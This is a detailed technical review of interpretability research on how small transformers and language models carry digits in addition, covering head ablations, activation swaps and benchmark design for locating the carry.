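| Head | Digits that went wrong | Digits for which the three-column rule needs the head |
|---|---|---|
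| Base | All six | All except the leading digit |
| Near | All except the units | All except the units |
| Far | All except the units and tens | All except the units and tens |

The match is close. The units need no carry, the tens can receive only a carry that starts in the units, and every higher digit may need both carry heads. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, a later version of their study of addition and subtraction, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) count 15 places where a one-layer network uses a head. This equals the table's total of 6 + 5 + 4.

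The one mismatch is the leading digit. The base head has no digits to add there, but ablating it still hurts performance. Quirke and Barez also saw more activity at the equals sign in the original network than the rule requires. They assume that the network has a better method for the top two digits, but they have not identified it.

Each head has one task partly because Quirke and Barez chose to study a network with three heads, whose attention pattern was the easiest to interpret. Networks with two or four heads also learned to add. With two heads, a single head attended to several digit pairs. With four, two heads attended to the same pairs, and ablating either one raised the loss.

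The MLP's role is the least certain part of the account. Quirke and Barez propose that it works as a lookup table, but write, "We haven't proven this experimentally." The far head has two possible results, the near head three and the base head ten, which makes 60 combinations. Under this proposal, the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. For example, if the base sum is 3, the near column sums to 9 and the far column carries, the table gives 4.

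There is also reason to doubt that the heads produce such clean results. If a head's attention depends only on position, its output is the sum of one vector for each digit, and such a sum cannot switch from "no carry" to "carry" exactly when the total reaches 10. Changing 0 + 9 to 1 + 9 would have to change the output, but then changing 0 + 0 to 1 + 0 would change it by the same amount, even though neither of those carries. Unless the attention weights also vary with the digits, the MLP has to compare the totals with 10 itself, not just look up a finished result.

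### Losses on each sub-task

Quirke and Barez also sorted the training sums by sub-task and plotted the loss on each. For the thousands digit, the losses on base sums and on carries from the next column started equally high. Both then fell quickly, with base sums ahead, and finally more slowly. Quirke and Barez suggest that these three phases correspond to memorising, discovering the algorithm and cleaning up. Memorising seems unlikely to explain the first phase, because the network received new sums in every batch.

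The loss stayed erratic throughout training on sums where a carry passes through a column whose digits add up to 9. This happened because the network failed when a carry had to pass through many such columns in a row, and some batches contained more of these sums than others.

The final losses on individual digits are harder to reconcile with the three-column rule. Any two adjacent columns each sum to 9 in 1 per cent of random sums, and the rule then does little better than a coin toss on the digit above them. The loss on each of the top three digits should therefore be at least 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007. Quirke and Barez report less than 0.001 for the top two digits and 0.003 for the thousands. The highest loss, 0.046, is on the tens, where the rule always determines the correct digit. These figures may come from too few sums to be reliable, or the network may depart from the rule in ways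 that the ablations didn't reveal.

### Which sums should fail

The three-column rule predicts that the network will get a sum wrong exactly when two adjacent columns each sum to 9 and a carry enters the lower of the two. When columns i-1 and i-2 both sum to 9, the carry into column i depends on a column that none of the heads attends to, and the rule sets that carry to 0.

| Sum | Correct answer | Answer by the three-column rule |
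|---|---|---|
| 00045 + 00055 | 000100 | 000100 |
| 00445 + 00555 | 001000 | 000000 |
| 04445 + 05555 | 010000 | 009000 |
| 44445 + 55555 | 100000 | 099000 |

In the last three sums, the carry reaches the hundreds but not the thousands, so the answer is 1000 too small. Checking whether a network gives these particular wrong answers would test the rule more strictly than counting its errors.

Quirke and Barez don't calculate how often this happens. It happens in every sum with a cascade of two or more columns, and such a cascade can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds:

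3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0135

The rule therefore fails on 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums, if we apply it to the leading digit too.

No other rule limited to the same three columns could do better. Suppose two or more adjacent columns each sum to 9, and this run starts above the units. The column below the run is as likely to sum to 10 or more, which sends a carry through the run, as to 8 or less. The network has no access to that column when it writes the digit above the run, so it will be wrong half the time whether or not it adds a carry. If the run starts in the units, there is never a carry, so leaving it out is always right. A network that always added a carry above such runs would fail on about 2.35 per cent of random sums.

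Quirke and colleagues don't say how they drew the million test sums on which their one-layer network made 12,621 errors, a rate of about 1.3 per cent. They probably didn't enrich the test sums as they did the training set. If they had, the three-column rule would have failed on about 13 per cent of them, assuming each column in an enriched sum had an even chance of being changed.

If the test sums were random, the rule predicts 13,500 errors, give or take about a hundred. The observed count is about 6 per cent lower, a gap too large to be due to chance. Quirke and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.24 to 1.28 per cent for the error rate, which excludes 1.35. Since 1.35 per cent is the lowest error rate any three-column rule can achieve, the network must sometimes use information from a fourth column.

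This is most likely to happen at the leading digit, given the unexplained activity at the equals sign. The rule gets only that digit wrong in about 4,500 of the 13,500 sums. If the network got it right in a fifth of these, the gap would disappear.

The comparison also rules out a simpler description of the network. In places, Quirke and colleagues describe the one-layer model as combining base sums with carries directly from the next column. A network that did only this would get every sum with a cascade wrong, which is 17.4 per cent of random sums.

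### More heads and more hard examples

Training on more cascades, using four or five heads, and lengthening the gap before the answer all failed to fix the one-layer network of Quirke and colleagues. The longer gap could not have helped, for the same reason that starting on the carries early could not. Adding heads might have worked, because five heads could attend to all five columns when the network wrote the leading digit.

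Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* that more heads help. They also trained one-layer decoders on five-digit sums in plain format, and reached 100 per cent accuracy with four heads. The table compares their results with the accuracy we would expect on random sums from a network that used a fixed number of columns for each answer digit. The comparison assumes that their figures count whole answers.

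| Heads | Accuracy found by Qiu and colleagues | Expected with one column per head | Expected with one column more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 5.0% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 82.6% | 98.65% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.65% | 99.91% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.91% | 99.996% |

With two or more heads, the results closely match the table's last column, which suggests that each network used one more digit column than it had heads. A single head could cover two digit columns by giving one much more weight than the other, as the hand-set powers-of-ten adder does with every digit column. The match is only circumstantial evidence, and the one-head network does better than even the table's last column predicts.

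Qiu and colleagues explain their attention maps differently. They say each head concentrates on only three adjacent digits, which is "insufficient for handling cascading" carries. But a network limited to three columns would have made about 135 errors on their 10,000 test sums, and the three-head network made about ten, so it must have used a fourth column on most of the sums that needed one.

The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measured success differently. Quirke and colleagues judged their repairs by the loss on training data full of long cascades. A network that used four columns would still fail on about 4.5 per cent of that data. Qiu and colleagues drew every digit at random, and the same network would fail on only 0.09 per cent of their sums. They didn't score accuracy by cascade length, and a test of 10,000 random sums contains on average less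 than one carry that crosses the whole sum. Their 100 per cent accuracy therefore doesn't show that a one-layer network can handle the longest cascades.

The three-head networks still differ in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues' network got 99.9 per cent of random sums right after training on 320,000 sums without added cascades. Quirke and colleagues' network got 98.7 per cent right after training on about 1.9 million sums, many of them enriched. Several training settings also differed, so we can't say what caused the gap in accuracy. A direct comparison would test both networks on a separate set of sums for each cascade length.

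Qiu and colleagues support the double staircase but add little evidence about what the heads do during addition, relying on attention maps and loss curves. They report head ablations only for multiplying a number by a single digit with the answer reversed. Each of three heads was crucial to a different task. Ablating the most important head for a task raised the loss to between 5.6 and 7.8, while ablating any other head raised it to at most 1.3. Their addition network also learned the units digit much faster than the other digits, unlike the networks that learned the top digit first.

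### An encoder with no visible carry

Kruthoff trained one-layer encoders with two heads on three-digit sums. None reached perfect accuracy, but attention changed suddenly in all six runs. At first, the heads did not line up the digits. Then the attention in the last two answer positions formed a staircase pattern, and the loss and accuracy improved at the same moment. The change could happen in one head before the other. Kruthoff calls it a phase transition and distinguishes it from grokking.

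Once the staircase is in place, the attention heads add the vectors of the two digits in each column. Kruthoff calls this addition naive because 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 give different vectors even though both sums equal 3. The rest of the network has to correct for the difference.

To see what the network represents, Kruthoff ran 20,000 sums through it and plotted the outputs of the attention and the MLP along the two directions in which they varied most. After the attention, the sums formed rough groups by whether the column's digits add up to 10 or more. Within each group, they followed the order of the answer digits from 0 to 9, though with a lot of overlap in the hundreds and tens. They never formed groups by whether a carry was due. Kruthoff concludes that the network doesn't implement the carrying algorithm.

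Long cascades can't explain this network's mistakes. Since all the sums are below 1000, the only possible cascade starts in the units and crosses the tens into the hundreds. The three-column rule would get every sum right, so Kruthoff's encoder does worse than a rule that Quirke and Barez's decoder seems to have learned. Its small size may be the reason, since its MLP has 128 hidden units, compared with 2,048 in the networks of Qiu and colleagues.

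The network may still detect a carry even though the groups are missing. In a one-layer network, the MLP can detect the carry and add it in the same step. The carry might then appear only in the activity of the MLP's hidden units, which Kruthoff did not plot for this network. The carry could also lie outside the two directions, as in some of the two-layer networks, where Kruthoff found it only in a direction with less variation.

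### How much of the school method each network has

All of these networks bring together the two digits of each column, as a person does. For Quirke and Barez's decoder, there is also strong evidence of a base sum and good evidence that it uses carries from the next two columns. But its carrying resembles carry-lookahead more than the school method. With g for a column that generates a carry and p for one that propagates it, the three-column rule is

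c_i ≈ g_(i-1) or (p_(i-1) and g_(i-2))

which is the lookahead formula cut off after two terms. A person works out the carry into the hundreds once and uses it to find the carry into the thousands. The decoder starts again for each digit. It checks whether the tens carry when it writes the hundreds, and checks again when it writes the thousands. Nobody has found a finished carry in it that passes from one column to the next.

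The networks of Qiu and colleagues may use the same formula with more terms. With enough terms the formula is exact for five-digit sums, but each further digit requires another term, so a network with a fixed number of heads would eventually have too few. Kruthoff's encoder shows the least of the school method. It pairs the digits and roughly separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones, but there is no direct evidence of how it carries.

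The order in which a model writes the digits matters as well as the number of layers. MicroAdder and the five-parameter hand-set adder have only one layer, but they write the units first and can handle long cascades. In plain format, the networks of Quirke and colleagues needed a second layer to handle them reliably.

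## Models that add digit pairs first and carry second

A two-layer transformer can add the digits of each column in its first layer and handle the carries in its second. Kruthoff found that two-layer encoders trained on three-digit sums work this way, and matched most of their components to a step of the school method. This is the closest match so far between a trained network's parts and the school method.

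### Five kinds of sum

Like the one-layer encoders, the two-layer networks have two heads and 128 hidden units per layer and use the three equals signs as slots for the answer digits. Kruthoff trained six networks from different random starting weights on 30 per cent of the 500,500 possible sums. All six reached perfect accuracy, which none of the one-layer networks did.

Kruthoff sorted the sums into five classes by where carries arise, to show which carries were affected when a network was damaged. The hundreds column never produces a carry, because every answer is below 1000. The shares in the table can be calculated by counting digit pairs.

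| Class | Example | Carry due in | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 425 = 656 | Nowhere | 33.2% |
| Units carry | 237 + 425 = 662 | Tens | 22.3% |
| Tens carry | 271 + 465 = 736 | Hundreds | 22.3% |
| Both carry | 277 + 465 = 742 | Tens and hundreds | 18.2% |
| Cascade | 345 + 258 = 603 | Tens and hundreds | 4.0% |

### From digit pairs to carries

In the first layer, attention forms a staircase pattern, with digits attending to the digit of the same place value in the other number. In 345 + 258, for example, a head can copy the 8 to the position of the 5 in 345. The residual stream there already holds the 5, so it then holds the sum of the two digits' vectors. This addition depends on a direct path that carries the stream around the heads unchanged. When Kruthoff removed that path, average accuracy fell to 13 per cent.

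The first MLP then separates column totals below 10 from the rest and treats 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one head brings each answer slot information from the column to its right, while the other head and the residual stream supply information from the slot's own column. The final MLP adds 1 where a carry is needed.

| Step | Component | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
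| Add the digits | First-layer attention | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Compare with 10 | First MLP | Below 10 | Exactly 9 | 10 or more |
| Decide where a one is due | Second-layer attention | Due | Due | Not due |
| Add it | Final MLP | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The evidence is strongest for the last row.

### Corrected accuracy

After removing a network's final MLP, Kruthoff checked whether the wrong digits were off by exactly one. Lower accuracy on sums with carries isn't enough to show that the MLP adds the carried one, since a digit can be wrong in nine ways. Kruthoff added one to the network's digit where a carry was due, subtracted one where none was due, and scored the digits again. The corrected accuracy is the share of digits that this adjustment makes right.

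The table gives both scores after Kruthoff replaced the final MLP's output with zeros, averaged over the six networks.

| Class | Hundreds, correct | Hundreds, corrected | Tens, correct | Tens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Units carry | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Tens carry | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both carry | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Cascade | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

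When only the tens carry, the networks without their final MLP got 14 per cent of hundreds digits right, and another 86 per cent became right once Kruthoff added the missing 1. The two figures add up to 100 per cent in every case, so the networks still added the digits in each column correctly and went wrong only by leaving out the carry. For 345 + 258, they would typically answer 593 instead of 603.

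The separation isn't perfect. Some hundreds digits still received their carry, and up to 11 per cent of the digits that needed no carry got one. Something outside the final MLP must therefore also affect whether the model adds a one.

### The head that decides

In each network, one of the two second-layer heads mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. Without it, the networks still added a one wherever a carry required it, but they also added many where none was needed. In sums without any carry, 48 per cent of hundreds digits and 69 per cent of tens digits were one too high.

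The damaged networks behind these averages differed widely, although Kruthoff describes them as unsure. Their scores varied by about 0.38 from network to network. The scores would hardly have varied if each network had added a one about half the time, so some networks must have added it in most cases and others in few.

The networks that added few unneeded carries must have had another source of information about carries. Without information from the column to the right, a network could make every due carry only by always adding one, which would make nearly all the other digits wrong. Kruthoff also notes that the decision head is typically not the only path.

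The direction of the errors doesn't mean much, because zero is an arbitrary value for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of ablation in language models, therefore repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. In Kruthoff's networks, zeros push the answer towards an extra one, but averages might push it the other way.

Without the decision head, the internal vectors at the tens slot no longer separated sums where only the tens carry from sums where both columns carry. In both classes the tens digits total 10 or more. The classes differ only in whether the units carry, which is the information the decision head should have brought. Removing the other head left the classes separate.

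### How many hidden units carry

Kruthoff also looked for the parts of the final MLP that do the carrying, by selecting the hidden units that were more active on some class of sums with carries than on sums without. In one network, this selected about 86 of the 128 units. When their outputs were set to zero, the network still got every digit right except those that needed a carry, all of which it got wrong. Adding 1 to each wrong digit corrected it. This result was cleaner than the one from removing the whole MLP.

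| Network | Hidden units in the final MLP | Units picked out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit encoder | 128 | about 86 | 67% |
| Wider encoder, different training settings | 512 | about 282 | 55% |
| Widest encoder | 1,024 | about 650 | 63% |
| Four-digit encoder | 128 | about 94 | 73% |
| Three-digit decoder | 128 | about 92 | 72% |

Carrying uses more than half of the MLP, rather than a few specialised units, in each of these networks, even when the MLP is eight times as wide. In most of the widest networks, removing the entire final MLP also damaged sums without carries, so the units not used for carrying had other functions.

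It matters how researchers choose which components to remove. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tested a pruning algorithm that searches for a small set of components that can do a task without the rest. Some components had a different role in the pruned network than in the full one. Kruthoff's selection is less exposed to this problem because it was based on the units' activity in the intact network, not on the effect of removing them. Removing 86 random units would be a useful control.

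The MLP began to handle carrying early in training. Kruthoff removed it after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and compared the resulting errors with those of a network that can't carry. The two sets of errors began to match more closely at a kink in the test loss, and their correlation reached 0.98 by the end of training.

### Where the carry shows up

Kruthoff also plotted these networks' internal vectors along their main directions of variation, as with the one-layer networks. After the first attention layer, the main direction already separated column totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. The first MLP tightened these groups, and a second direction now distinguished totals of 9 in the tens and units.

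The 9 in the tens is the undecided state U, which a network needs in order to resolve a cascade. But a 9 in the units never receives a carry, so the school method doesn't need to single it out. Kruthoff's explanation is that an answer digit of 9, before any carry, can come only from a total below 10. The networks may therefore be marking 9 for that reason rather than because it is undecided, even if the second layer then uses it as the undecided state.

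After the second attention, the vectors at the hundreds slot formed new groups, with the three classes that need a carry there separated from the two that don't. The cascade class was among the three, although its tens digits total only 9. The grouping therefore follows the resolved carry, since grouping by local carry would have put cascades with the sums that need no carry. The one-layer networks never showed this grouping. After the final MLP, the vectors were grouped by answer digit instead.

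One network also arranged the digits in a pentagon at the tens slot, just before the final MLP. The digits 0 and 5 shared a corner, 1 and 6 shared the next, and so on. When there was a carry, the answer digits shifted by one corner. We would expect this shift if the corners represented base sums, because a base sum of 5 gives the answer 5 without a carry and 6 with one, so both answers would appear at the same corner. A third direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and also digits below 5 from the rest. On this reading, the network keeps the base sum and the carry separate until the final MLP combines them.

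Kruthoff found that the final MLP also brings together vectors that lead to the same answer digit, such as a base sum of 5 with a carry and a base sum of 6 without one. The spread in their similarity shrank to 42 per cent of its earlier size in the hundreds and 13 per cent in the tens. It also shrank to 28 per cent in the units, which never receive a carry, so this measure doesn't isolate carrying.

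### Four digits, three layers and a decoder

The four-digit version is the best test of whether the result depends on a small task. About 50 million such sums have answers below 10,000, and a network of this size has only about 200,000 parameters. Kruthoff analysed one network, which reached perfect accuracy. Without its final MLP, the network got every digit that needed a carry wrong, and adding one to each of those digits corrected them all. The network also had a decision head.

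In three-layer models, the final MLP still added most carries, but no single head determined where they were due. Removing any one head from the last two layers had little effect. In some networks, Kruthoff had to remove all the attention in the second layer and one head in the third to produce the familiar pattern of extra ones. These models also handled cascades differently. Without the final MLP, the tens digit in a cascade was still right 99 per cent of the time, so an earlier component must already have turned the 9 into a 0.

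In the decoder versions, the first layer adds the digits of each column at the positions of the second number, before the model outputs the first answer digit. The second layer then retrieves the results, with one head retrieving the current column's result and the other retrieving the result from the column to its right. The table compares the hundreds digits in sums where only the tens column carries, with the final MLP removed.

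| Network | Correct | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer encoder | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Three-layer encoder | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Two-layer decoder | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The decoder's final MLP thus accounts for somewhat less of the carrying. Training settings also made a difference. In one two-layer encoder trained on a tenth of the sums, the first layer already used the column to the right. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removing the whole final MLP gave a clean result in only one network of six, although removing only selected hidden units worked in the other five. The same steps recur across these networks, but not always in the same components.

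### Where the school method and the network part ways

Unlike a person, Kruthoff's encoders add all the columns in the first layer and then, in most cases, work out all the carries in the second. Three-digit sums are too short to test whether the carries ripple. The carry into the tens depends only on the units digits, so it is available after the first layer. Combining it with the state of the tens gives the carry into the hundreds, and this step is the same in rippling and lookahead.

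The four-digit network is more revealing. In 1445 + 2558 = 4003, for example, the carry passes through two columns that total 9. If the second layer settles the carries into the hundreds and the thousands at the same time, the thousands slot can't use the finished carry from the hundreds and must instead use information from further right, as in carry-lookahead. Such sums make up only 0.4 per cent of the four-digit task, and neither task includes a longer cascade.

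Removing a component also doesn't show which variable it holds. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation corresponds to a model with a binary variable for whether a concept has been erased, but no variable for the concept's values. The decision head might supply a finished carry, the three-way state of the next column, or that column's total, from which the final MLP could compute the carry. Losing any of these could cause the same errors. The grouping of the vectors suggests a finished carry, but Kruthoff didn't test whether changing that grouping changes the answer. Satariyan and colleagues ran such a test on their multiplication network by swapping in vectors with a different carry.

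### Does a penalty on attention reveal the school method or create it?

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) compare ordinary and penalized attention on two-digit addition in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which also appeared as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. Their comparison offers another apparent match. Both of their addition networks have one head per layer.

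In the penalized network, a gate opens or shuts each connection between two positions, depending on their contents. Training penalizes the expected number of open gates. A shut gate blocks the connection completely, whereas an ordinary attention head can make the weight very small but not zero.

The network's first layer pairs the digits, and its second layer attends to the carry only when there is one. No token contains the carry, so the second layer must be attending to a position where earlier computation stored it. The evidence is attention patterns for a few example sums, from one network of each kind.

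The penalty probably explains why the head attends only when needed. Each connection adds to the penalty, so the total is lower if the head opens one only for a carry of 1 and a missing connection represents 0. An ordinary head can't do this because its attention weights must add up to 1. It always attends to something, though that could be a position with no useful information.

Kruthoff's networks also add digit pairs first and carry second, and they were trained without a penalty. The penalty used by Draye and colleagues may have favoured a method that networks can learn anyway. But Draye and colleagues trained their two addition networks separately, so we can't infer what the network trained without the penalty computes from the one trained with it.

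Draye and colleagues' work on GPT-2 suggests that the penalty changes the computation even when applied to a network that is already trained. On two language tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same before and after. For individual attention connections, the overlap was only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues say that the method "induces new computational organisation".

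*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to test the connection directly. The researchers trained a network whose weights were mostly zero alongside an ordinary one, together with "bridges" that translate the internal vectors of one into those of the other. They then changed a value in the sparse network that seemed to represent whether a piece of code had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When they translated this change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to close with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

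A researcher could do the same with two adders. They would switch the carry from 0 to 1 in the sparse adder, translate that change into the ordinary adder, and check whether the ordinary adder's next digit goes up by one. If it did, the sparse adder would help explain how the ordinary one works, at least for that carry.

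## Designing activation swaps that isolate the carry

Unlike an ablation, an interchange intervention can show whether a component holds the carry. Most of the effort goes into choosing the base and source sums, because in many pairs transferring the carry gives the same answer as transferring a digit.

### The criterion and the score

The researcher makes the same swap in the network and in an algorithm, here column addition. In the algorithm, they work out the base but give the carry c_i the value it has in the source. In the network, they run the base but replace the activation that supposedly holds c_i with the one from the source. The algorithm describes the network correctly, as far as this carry is concerned, if both always give the same answer:

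network(base, activation from source) = algorithm(base, c_i from source)

This is the criterion of causal abstraction, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies to trained networks. Few networks meet it for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs for which the network meets it. This score depends heavily on which pairs they choose.

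### One base, two sources

In the base problem, 243 + 516 = 759, the units sum to 9, so no carry enters the tens. Using 243 + 518 = 761 as the source changes one digit and produces a carry, but this swap can't show whether the copied activation holds the carry or the source's finished tens digit. Either one should change the base's tens digit from 5 to 6.

The source 318 + 127 = 445 also carries into the tens, but its tens digit is 4. With this source, the answer is 769 if the swap moves the carry and 749 if it moves the tens digit. The table adds two other quantities that the activation might hold.

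| What the activation holds | Answer with source 243 + 518 | Answer with source 318 + 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry into the tens | 769 | 769 |
| Finished tens digit | 769 | 749 |
| Base sum of the tens | 759 | 739 |
| Total of the units column, used for both the units digit and the carry | 761 | 765 |

The second source gives a different answer in every row. The last row matters because a carry always comes with a units digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a related test on language models, which replaces the units digit and checks whether a carry follows into the tens. The paper concludes that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

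Swapping in an activation from a source problem with the same carry as the base but different digits, such as 312 + 124 = 436, should leave the answer at 759 if the activation holds only the carry. If the swap also moves the source's tens digit, the answer would change to 739.

### Which kind of carry?

The carry into the tens column depends only on the units digits. In higher columns, an activation that seems to hold a carry could hold the resolved carry, the local carry or the three-way carry state. Kruthoff's ablations did not determine which of these applies to the decision head.

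To distinguish the resolved carry, the local carry and the three-way state, the source problem needs a cascade. In 345 + 258 = 603, the tens digits sum to 9 and receive a carry from the units, so the resolved carry into the hundreds is 1, the local carry is 0, and the three-way state is U. The researcher copies the activation into two base problems, one without a carry from the units and one with.

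| What the activation holds | Base 243 + 516 = 759 | Base 247 + 516 = 763 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved carry (1) | 859 | 863 |
| Three-way state (U) | 759 | 863 |
| Local carry (0) | 759 | 763 |

A U passes on whatever carry comes from the base's own units, so it changes the second answer but not the first. Testing on only one of the bases would not be enough.

### Searching for the right part of the vector

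A network may store the carry as a direction in its internal vector, to which many neurons contribute, rather than in particular neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two resulting values sum to more than 1.8. This gives the right output for all four input pairs.

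Suppose we run this network on (0, 1) and replace its first hidden value with the one from (1, 1). If that value held the first input, the output should become "true". But the hidden values become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, each equals one of the inputs, and the same swap makes the output "true".

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a suitable rotation:

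1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record both internal vectors.
2. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the base run continue.
5. Compare the answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The k coordinates define a subspace, and only the part of the vector inside it changes:

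new vector = base vector + P(source vector - base vector)

where P projects onto the subspace.

Training rewards any subspace that produces the desired answers. If all the training pairs are like 243 + 516 and 243 + 518, a subspace that holds the tens digit of the sum does as well as one that holds the carry.

A subspace that holds both units digits could pass as a carry, even with a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". One subspace seemed to hold this relation with 100 per cent accuracy, but it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. To check for this in addition, a researcher could look for a smaller part of the subspace that transfers only one of the two digits when swapped. No such part should exist if the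 network has already reduced the digits to a carry.

### A benchmark test that seemed to work

Researchers have also swapped activations in small trained adders, but the clearest warning about the choice of pairs comes from work on pretrained language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included the carry in two-digit addition among the variables to find in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. In Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, they copied activations at either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the second number.

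Half of their sources were random sums. They designed the other half to flip the carry and change little else. Their main text describes these sources as keeping the carry unchanged, but its own example and the appendix show that they flip it. For instance, they paired the base 17 + 75 = 92 with the source 11 + 71 = 82, and 82 is also what the base gives without its carry.

With the carry-flipping sources, the swap appeared to succeed in the middle layers of Llama. But the two numbers being added have the same tens digits in base and source, so the sum's tens digit changes exactly when the carry does. Mueller and colleagues think they had probably found the sum's tens digit instead of the carry. When they used random sources, in which the carry and the sum's tens digit vary independently, they saw "a total failure".

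The pairs were even weaker than this explanation suggests. In the example, the expected answer of 82 is also the source's answer, so a swap that copied the entire answer would pass. The same is true of the other carry-flipping pair they print, 27 + 64 = 91 with source 21 + 60 = 81.

We can use this to interpret the benchmark's overall scores, which average the two kinds of source. Two random sums have the same carry out of the units with probability

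0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

so a swap that does nothing gets about half of the random pairs right and none of the carry-flipping ones, or 25 per cent overall. If all the carry-flipping pairs resemble the two examples, a swap that copies the whole answer gets nearly all of them right and almost none of the random ones, or about 50 per cent. Distributed alignment search averaged 31 per cent across the layers of Gemma and 54 per cent across those of Llama. Neither average is far above what a swap could score without moving a carry.

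Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a way that a linear method can't find. Llama also treats a multi-digit number as a single token, so it doesn't receive the digits in separate columns as the small adders do.

### Letting the model supply the target

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tried a different way of training the subspace on the same benchmark. For each sum, they list one answer with the carry and one without, such as 75 and 65 for 47 + 28, and compare the model's probabilities for the two. If the answer with the carry is more probable for the source, it should also be more probable for the base after a swap, and likewise for the answer without it. Training on randomly paired sums adjusts the subspace to achieve this.

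The method takes its targets from the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a prepared list of pairs with their expected answers. This saves less work for the carry than for other variables, because the researcher has to solve the sum to write down the two answers, as Muratore and Mathis acknowledge.

The table shows the average accuracy across layers, with the best layer in brackets. Published versions of the benchmark give different carry scores. Muratore and Mathis use the latest scores, which they could reproduce from the released code.

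| What the swap replaces | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 26% (26%) | 26% (26%) |
| Whole vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Subspace from Programmable Semantic Interventions | 38% (46%) | 52% (64%) |

The new method does better on Gemma and about equally well on Llama. The random subspace scores almost exactly what we calculated for a swap that does nothing.

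Muratore and Mathis also scored the swaps by a second rule, based only on which of the two listed answers the model ranks higher. At layer 19, the subspace scored 46.3 per cent under the benchmark's rule and 71.3 per cent under the second. They conclude that the carry does move, but that the model often then writes a number that is neither of the two listed answers.

A subspace that held the finished tens digit could produce much the same scores. It would pass the carry-flipping pairs under both rules. On random pairs it would usually lead to a number outside the listed pair, and the model's preference between the two listed answers would be close to chance. Overall, it would score roughly 55 per cent under the benchmark's rule and 75 per cent under the other. Separate scores for each kind of source would help to tell the two possibilities apart, but Muratore and Mathis report only the combined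 figures for the carry.

They then trained a controller that sets the carry directly, with no source sum. At layer 21 of Gemma, the model gave the requested answer 64 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when training also rewarded the model for keeping its probability on the two listed answers. Copying from a real source sum achieved 51 per cent, no better than chance. So a researcher can sometimes shift the model's answer up or down by ten. This doesn't show that the model normally uses a carry there, because adding ten to a running total would have the same effect. Muratore and Mathis caution that a subspace can change the output by a route unrelated to the variable it is supposed to hold.

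### Reading the carry and moving it

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) set a stricter test for Olmo-3-7B, an open language model that writes out its working. Dalton matched four-digit sums so that flipping the carry into one column should change only that column's digit. A swap counted as a success only if the model then gave the complete predicted answer.

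Distributed alignment search succeeded on 1 of 64 new pairs in an early version of the model and on 8 of 64 in the final version, even though its subspaces took up about half of the internal vector. Dalton also copied whole vectors at the eight tokens just before the model worked on the column. This left the other digits intact in 92 per cent of cases but never produced the predicted answer.

Yet a simple probe could read the incoming carry from the vector at the end of the prompt with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. When Dalton pushed the vector along the probe's direction to reverse the carry, the answer changed no more than it did after equally large pushes in random directions. The model may therefore not use the trace of the carry that the probe found. Dalton notes that the carry could still be spread over more tokens or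 layers than these swaps covered.

### Components that cover for each other

Failed swaps are hard to interpret partly because a network can hold the same carry in several places. Suppose two heads supply the carry, and the final MLP adds one if either signals it. Removing either head alone then changes nothing, much as in Kruthoff's three-layer encoders.

When two heads both signal the carry and either signal is enough to add it, the effect of swapping one head's activation depends on the direction of the swap. Changing the head's signal from 0 to 1 adds a carry, as predicted. Changing it from 1 to 0 has no effect, because the other head still signals 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of swap, the model's output would match the prediction 50 per cent of the time, even though each head encodes the carry correctly. A researcher can detect this by scoring the two directions separately, then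 swapping both heads together.

In general, the effects of single components don't simply add up. Mueller and colleagues suggest this as one reason why measuring each connection's exact effect separately didn't always identify the best set of connections in their benchmark.

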